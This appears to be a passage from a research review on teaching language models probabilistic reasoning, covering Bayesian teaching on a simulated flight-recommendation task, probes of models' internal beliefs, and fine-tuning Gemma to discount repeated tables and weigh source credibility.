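A model can also learn from a program that weighs the evidence correctly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, call this Bayesian teaching. Their task has five rounds. In each round, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which one the user preferred. Each user has fixed preferences about price, duration, number of stops and departure time, which the assistant has to infer from the user's choices.

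The researchers wrote a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. It starts by treating all 624 possible sets of preferences as equally likely and, after each choice, rules out the sets that the choice contradicts. Its recommendations were right 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B stayed at 36 to 38%, only slightly better than guessing.

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned these three models on example conversations. In one set, the assistant always recommended the flight the user would choose. In the other, it recommended the flight the Bayesian program would have picked, even when that was wrong. The table shows accuracy after five rounds for the models with the best and worst final results on flights. Neither model trained on hotels or web shopping.

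| Model and training | Flights | Hotels | Web shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, untrained | 37% | 37% | 54% |
| Gemma 2 9B, correct answers | 61% | 53% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, Bayesian program | 76% | 66% | 73% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, untrained | 37% | 36% | 43% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, correct answers | 53% | 48% | 66% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Bayesian program | 68% | 59% | 69% |

The Bayesian program makes mistakes, but it is a better teacher than one that is always right, because the always-right teacher's answers depend on user preferences that the model has no access to. Suppose a user's choices so far make it 70% likely that they care most about price and 30% likely that they care most about stops. The Bayesian program recommends the cheap flight every time. The always-right teacher recommends it for 70% of such users and the nonstop flight for the other 30%, although the model has the same evidence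 in every case. The model could learn the 70–30 split from enough of these answers, but the program's recommendations contain less noise.

A user's choice between two flights that differ only in price is stronger evidence of their preference about price than a choice between flights that differ in every way. Untrained Gemma did not respond to this difference. Training on correct answers made it somewhat sensitive to how informative a choice was, and Bayesian teaching made it considerably more sensitive.

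The trained models also improved over the rounds when 500 people replaced the simulated users. Bayesian teaching again beat training on correct answers, but its advantage over the untrained models was less consistent. People have predictable tastes, such as a preference for cheap flights, so the untrained models guessed well from the start even though they learned nothing from people's choices.

Training on correct answers may leave a model with information it doesn't use. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) compared the two trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the Bayesian program matched the program's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers. The researchers used probes to estimate each version's beliefs about the user from its internal activity, then calculated the best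 recommendation from those beliefs. The calculated recommendations matched the program's more often than the models' own recommendations did, by 2 percentage points for the first version and 9 for the second, so the second version's beliefs supported better recommendations than it gave.

They also replaced part of each version's internal activity with a pattern that represented a particular preference, such as low prices. The version trained on the Bayesian program then correctly changed or kept its recommendation with a balanced accuracy of 77%. The other version scored 52%, about the same as chance.

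These results are encouraging, but the task differs from weighing search results. Most of the evidence came from simulated users whose choices always followed their preferences, so the models did not have to judge whether to believe it. The models also imitated the program's recommendations rather than its probabilities. This works for flights, where a recommendation depends on several preferences and so reveals much about the beliefs behind it. But an ideal observer with no prior view would give the reported answer whether the source is right 95% or 65% of the time, so a model that copied those answers would not learn to tell the two sources apart.

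### Training on repetition and source records

Schuster and colleagues trained a model to correct one error, giving extra weight to a table that is printed twice. Their method doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. The researchers give an unchanged copy of Gemma-3-4B two conflicting tables, each with a named source, and record the probability it assigns to each answer. They give a second copy the same prompt with one table repeated, and train it to move its probabilities towards those of the first. A smaller part of the training keeps the second copy's answers to prompts without repetition close to those of the original.

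The researchers trained the model with newspapers and individuals as sources, and tested it with government agencies and social media accounts. They also told the trained model to consider the credibility of its sources. Before training, repeating a table that had no source shifted the model's preference by 45.9 percentage points when that table competed with a government table. After training, the shift was 9.6 points, 79.2% less. When neither table was repeated, the trained model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government table. In conflicts between a government agency and a social media account, the effect of repetition fell by 78.3%.

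The model may have learned to ignore repeated text rather than consider where it came from. The training examples repeated tables word for word, and the tests included neither reworded copies nor separate observations that agreed. A model that ignored any second report would pass the repetition test but lose the benefit of independent confirmation. The method also keeps whatever preferences the model began with, so it can't correct a model that favors the wrong kind of source.

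Training on the reliability of sources would address that problem. Schuster and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Pan and colleagues that trained models to use credibility information when they write an answer. Existing experiments could also supply training material. In Zhang and colleagues' case of the two disagreeing observers, for example, the better observer's answer has a probability of 0.80 if the prior is even, and swapping the track records lowers that answer's probability to 0.20. If the reward fell with the squared distance from these values, a model that ignored the records and always gave 0.50 would lose 0.09 each time. The same kind of reward would also work for reports that share an origin, since Shao and colleagues' formula gives the justified belief for any degree of dependence.

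A model might still learn to solve such puzzles without applying the lesson to ordinary web pages, which don't come with a track record. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, some of the benefits of training shrank just because the test asked about belief and action in separate conversations. Training on real evidence is harder because the justified belief is unknown, but developers can use outcomes instead if they have enough of them. Igoe and colleagues had outcomes for their biological hypotheses, and the model they trained for that task came closest to updating by the right amount. For web pages, a developer would need questions whose answers later became known and the pages available beforehand, including enough bad pages for the model to learn to tell them from good ones.
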